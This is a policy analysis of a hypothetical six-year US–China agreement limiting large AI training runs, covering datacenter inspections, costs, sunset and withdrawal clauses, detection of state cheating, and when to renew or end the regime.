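The largest sites leave much less time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that this datacenter in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest datacenter. At those sizes, Horinger could exceed the limit in about a year and Colossus 2 in about 25 days. Inspectors could therefore visit smaller sites occasionally but would have to watch the largest ones all the time.

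### Six years of inspections

The agreement allows large training runs only at 24 "training sites", 16 in the United States and 8 in China. Every other declared site is a "service site", where operators must connect the chips with links too slow for large training runs. AI Frontiers also suggests that inspectors could confirm that sites have been converted in this way. This gives inspectors a task they can finish, as the destruction of missiles did under the INF Treaty. Companies can keep building service sites without adding much to the inspectors' work.

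| Year | Training sites | Service sites | Visits to service sites | Devices installed | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 80 | 80 | 480 | 324 |
| 2 | 24 | 100 | 120 | 1,080 | 306 |
| 3 | 24 | 120 | 100 | 1,980 | 255 |
| 4 | 24 | 140 | 100 | 2,880 | 210 |
| 5 | 24 | 160 | 100 | 2,880 | 210 |
| 6 | 24 | 180 | 100 | 2,880 | 210 |
| Closing, 120 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,880 falling to 0 | 80 falling to 0 |

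The starting total of 104 sites is a guess, but probably the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI has mapped 86 sites worldwide that hold an estimated 44 percent of all AI computing power. Few owners would have to make declarations, since Epoch AI finds that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The split between the countries is less certain. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75 percent of total performance and China 15 percent. The example gives China a larger share of the training sites than its share of performance because Chinese sites are smaller.

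Inspectors visit each service site once to confirm that its connections are slow, and make the remaining visits at random. From year three they make 80 random visits a year, so a site's chance of receiving one falls from 67 to 44 percent as companies build more sites. The INF Treaty's inspection quota fell in steps, but here the number of visits stays level until the last day because a government has most reason to start early when the limit is about to lapse.

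In the first year the regime relies on people, with 10 resident inspectors and 20 cameras and power meters at each training site. Technicians then add 100 network taps to each site, finishing in year four. Once a site's taps work, the number of resident inspectors there falls to five. This timetable may be optimistic. AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors with broad access could verify limits now, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) judges that states could not yet verify rules on datacenter computation and would need a few years of serious effort to do so. The regime would then have its full set of devices for only its last three years. No chip contains a lock, so nobody has to keep signing licences after the regime ends.

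Both governments lend the inspectors from their own agencies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Pay could be a problem, because the same researchers put the salaries of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At an average of $400,000 a year per person, including travel and housing, the 1,515 staff-years in the table would cost $606 million. Devices at $20,000 each and a closing fund of $40 million bring the total to about $700 million, roughly a ninth of what Epoch AI estimates Horinger cost to build. If each person cost $1 million a year, the total would be about $1.6 billion.

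### The clauses that end it

1. The limit, the inspections and all rights of access end on the last day of year six. The two governments may end them sooner if both agree that the limit is no longer necessary, but no condition can make them last longer.
2. To continue, the governments must sign a new agreement of at most two years, and each must approve it by the same procedure as the first.
3. Either side may withdraw on six months' notice, but not in the first two years. Inspectors stay until the notice runs out.
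4. A closing period of 120 days follows. Staff may use it only to remove equipment and delete data, and may collect nothing new.
5. Officials may use what inspectors collect only to judge compliance. Before the first inspection, both countries exempt this data from domestic laws that would let other agencies demand it.
6. The governments pay the closing fund at the start, so that shutting down never depends on a new budget vote.
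7. Technicians from both sides remove each device against a list of serial numbers. Operators delete the records they hold, and governments delete their copies of the site lists.
8. For two years after closing, each government keeps 20 trained people on call, together with the manuals and device designs. They have no access to sites and keep no inspection data.

Because the condition can only bring the date forward, a dispute about whether AI has become safe can't prolong the regime.

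Removing the equipment should be the easy part. Twelve teams, each removing ten of its 240 devices a day, would finish in 24 working days. The rest of the 120 days is for disputes and final checks of the operators' records. Clause 7 relies on trust for the governments' copies of the site lists.

Research on treaties generally supports a fixed term. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) reports that states designed most of 234 randomly chosen agreements to end, and argues that fixed terms are better when states can't predict how an agreement will work or who will gain from it. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) describes duration clauses as insurance for states that might otherwise refuse to commit.

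The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota, was set to last for a limited term. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries expected their own production to grow. The limited term let both groups sign. Later agreements changed the quotas, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably not have joined an open-ended agreement. She counts the eventual end of the system as a success because it had solved the problems it was created to address.

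The United States and China have a similar quarrel over relative position. NIPP (2026) argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else while it tries to catch up, and that AI is a general-purpose capability that arms control cannot easily count and cap. A six-year term would reduce the first worry, because neither side would have to accept today's ranking for good, but it would do little to make AI easier to count and cap. The coffee analogy is also limited, because exporters who let an agreement lapse lost money but could negotiate another, while a lapse in AI monitoring might be irreversible.

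A fixed term may also shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate, though states may choose fixed terms for easier subjects. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the choice of term depends a good deal on existing laws and institutions, as well as on uncertainty. The United States and China have hardly any such laws or institutions for AI.

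The example creates no permanent organisation, which is usual. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a book by Koremenos, the average agreement has a withdrawal clause and sets up no new intergovernmental body. However, 63 percent of disarmament agreements give an international organisation a formal role in monitoring. An outside body might make the findings more credible to other countries, but it would also be harder to close.

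Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* explains that if withdrawal is too easy, states quit whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and if it is too hard, they refuse to join or they cheat. The most common notice periods are twelve and six months. The two-year bar on withdrawal follows the Paris climate agreement, which allowed no exit for three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced an American exit in June 2017, but it did not take effect until November 2020, and the next president reversed it 107 days later. The analogy is loose because a delayed exit from a climate agreement gives nobody a sudden military advantage.

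The 120-day cap on the savings clause is much stricter than the terms of many bilateral investment treaties, which protect existing investments for another ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. Investment lawyers call such a provision a "sunset clause", although it extends protection. CCSI (2024), a Columbia University centre on investment law, recommends that countries ending such a treaty ideally agree to neutralise the clause as well. Leaving long protection out of an AI agreement is easier than negotiating its removal later.

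### A suspected violation in year five

In year five, American analysts notice that a Chinese training site is drawing more power than its declared work should need. Under the agreement, the United States can send inspectors within 48 hours, outside the ordinary quota. A joint team then has 30 days to report. If it can't agree on a finding, the United States may suspend its own compliance or leave on 14 days' notice. The dispute doesn't change the expiry date, because otherwise any accusation could prolong the regime.

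Thirty days would be reasonable in year one but probably too long by year five. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival AI powers. Both stop improving their AI, but they keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later advances faster. This shortens the response window, the time a country has to act on a secret advance before it loses its position. For two equally capable rivals, in the case where a lead of 12 months' progress at the original full speed would be decisive, the window after *y* years is

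w = 12 × log₂(1 + 1/2ʸ) months.

That gives 12 months at the start, 7 after one year and 3.9 after two. Extending the formula gives about 32 days at the start of year five and 16 days at the end. The joint team could use up the entire window before it reported.

The calculation assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research on more capable AI stops completely. The example bans only the largest runs, so the real window could be even shorter. In Gan's main case, where one country starts six months behind, monitoring is worth its cost to both sides only until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both countries would extend this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. All these dates fall in the first half of a six-year agreement. The exact months mean little because they depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but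 the shrinking window follows from the growth in computing power.

Gan also calculates that a 32 percent chance of detection in time would be enough to deter cheating in this case, because a government that was caught would lose the benefits of cooperation. But a government that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of not being caught in time. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring.

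Starting in year four, the drafters could shorten the investigation to a week, which would require both sides to keep teams ready near the training sites. They could also cap the number of new chips, since in Gan's model the window shrinks only because computing power grows. A serious agreement of this length would probably need both. However, a cap would give inspectors a second limit to check and would cost industry far more than the inspections would.

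The inspectors' routine queries would give early warning that the agreement had become too slow to handle a real dispute. One such sign would be operators taking two days to explain a discrepancy in year two but three weeks in year four.

### An advance that makes small clusters dangerous

Suppose that in year three researchers find a training method that needs a hundredth of the computation. A model that used to take 10²⁷ FLOP now takes 10²⁵, and an undeclared site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could train it in 29 days. If both governments consent, the agreement lets them lower the limit on training. It also lets them reduce the threshold for declaring a site to 1,000 H100-equivalents, but only once. A site just below the new threshold would need about 289 days to train the same model.

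That restores some margin, but finding the sites becomes much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and employ few people who might talk. They note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. At least hundreds of thousands had no known owner, and a violator would now need only about a thousand.

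The slow connections at service sites could also stop preventing training. Harack and colleagues plan on the pessimistic assumption that developers can spread training across many datacenters with little loss of efficiency. The largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If the assumption came true by year six, inspectors would have to treat all 180 service sites as training sites. Posting five resident inspectors at each would add 900 people to a staff of 210.

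The agreement doesn't allow that expansion. If the single reduction is not enough, the governments have 60 days to negotiate a replacement. If they fail, the regime ends early and closes in the usual way. A government that feared AI above all would find this perverse, because the inspectors would go home just as the danger grew. The alternative, automatic expansion, would give both governments' officials access to far more places than their legislatures had approved. The example does worst on this test, and no wording seems able to fix the problem.

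Several new sites with 9,000 or 9,500 H100-equivalents would suggest that companies were building to stay just under the threshold. Published research that matched the performance of last year's models with far less computation would be another warning, and might come earlier.

### A government that wants to keep the devices

Near the end of year six, American officials propose keeping the network taps in place to catch companies that break export controls. Under the agreement, the two governments jointly own every device, so neither can keep one on its own. An operator may disconnect its taps once the closing period ends. The ban on other uses also stops prosecutors from taking serial numbers from the declarations.

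The proposal would have support in Washington. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire recommends combining a narrow dialogue on AI safety with "maximum pressure on export controls". Chinese experts would see the proposal differently. A commentary from Fudan University predicts that projects buying more than 1,000 American chips will need Washington's approval before they can apply for a licence, and criticises such reviews as a "largely one-way transparency requirement". If inspection equipment were later used for American export controls, that would confirm this view, and China would be unlikely to admit inspectors again.

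The clauses protect the devices and the data but can't stop a later Congress from ordering new devices. The day after the agreement expired, Congress could make identical taps a condition for exporting chips to third countries, and China could order its own companies to install them. The restart clause makes this easier because it preserves tested designs and trained people. Destroying the designs would reduce the temptation but would mean starting from nothing if the danger returned.

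If the agency that enforces export controls began lending the regime many of its inspectors, or asked for money to train its own officers on the taps, someone would already be planning to use the regime for a second purpose. These signs may appear years before that use begins.

### An inspectorate that asks for more work

In year four, the head of the inspectorate suggests that its staff also test new models for their ability to help with biological weapons. The staff already work inside the training sites, and the tests might well be useful. AI Frontiers describes this flexibility as an advantage of human inspectors, who could also enforce limits on later stages of training or on how long AI systems work without supervision.

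Under the agreement, the inspectorate can't accept a new task or spend its budget on one. For any new task, the governments would have to sign a separate agreement with its own staff, money and end date. Koremenos describes a similar practice in American food aid, where the United States and Taiwan signed four short agreements between 1957 and 1967 and changed the list of goods as their needs changed. Cooperation continued, but each government had to decide what it still wanted before signing the next agreement.

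This rule would slow the response to a real emergency, since even a short agreement might take months. It also wouldn't stop the two governments from widening the task if both wanted to, because they can amend whatever they signed. Borrowed staff have jobs to return to, so they have less personal reason to prolong the work. Their home agencies may still want to prolong it, since few intelligence services would willingly give up a daily presence in a rival's best datacenters.

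Warning signs usually precede requests of this kind. The inspectorate might advertise for biologists or ask to extend secondments beyond the closing date. Its yearly report might also begin to cover risks unrelated to the size of training runs.

### Ending too early or too late

At the end of year six, the two governments must choose between closing the regime and negotiating another two years. Ending it too early could allow a catastrophe. Waiting too long delays the benefits of better AI, gives officials longer to misuse their access, and makes the regime more likely to become permanent.

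Let *p* be the amount by which two more years would reduce the probability of a catastrophe, and *L* the loss it would cause. Let *C* be the ordinary cost of the two years, *q* the chance that renewal leads to a permanent regime, and *K* the harm from that. Renewal is worthwhile if

p × L > C + q × K.

Suppose *L* is 10, *C* is 0.02 and *K* is 2, all measured in years of world economic output. If *q* is 10 percent, renewing for two more years is justified only if it reduces the risk by at least 2.2 percentage points. If *q* is 1 percent, a reduction of 0.4 points is enough. In the last column of the table, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 years of output, a value someone might choose if they expected it to kill everyone.

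| Reduction in risk from two more years | 10% chance of permanence | 1% chance of permanence | 10% chance of permanence, far larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | End | End | Renew |
| 1 point | End | Renew | Renew |
| 5 points | Renew | Renew | Renew |

People who expect extinction would renew in every row, and the ending clauses would hardly affect their decision. For someone in the middle row with the ordinary loss, the decision depends on whether the regime could still end later. Credible ending clauses can therefore make another term easier to accept, because a two-year renewal is less likely to turn into twenty years.

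The case for renewing a pause depends on how much risk the extra time would remove, which may be little even if AI is very dangerous. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development by one country alone has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a race between two has an 80 percent chance. A shared pause of one year reduces the risk to 27 percent, two years to 7, three to 2.3 and four to 1.5. The fourth year removes only 0.8 percentage points, which would justify renewal if the chance of permanence were 1 percent but not if it were 10. These results assume that all danger ends once the first country reaches the most advanced level, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If both countries continue until each reaches that level, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year pause is still 79 percent.

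A higher estimate of risk doesn't always make an agreement last longer either. When Gan uses the 75 percent scenario to set the payoffs, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that a government that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than resume its own development, so its threat to respond isn't credible. At 25 percent, governments gain too little from cooperating to justify the cost of monitoring after the first few days. Halving that cost extends cooperation to 5.3 months.

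Keeping trained staff on call makes it somewhat less risky to end the regime early. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and such preparations could be useful after an agreement ends as well as before one begins. If both governments consented again, the staff might return to the training sites with cameras in about 90 days, but Colossus 2 could exceed the old limit in 25 days. The reserve would therefore help against a danger that built up over several months, but not against a government that had already decided to race.
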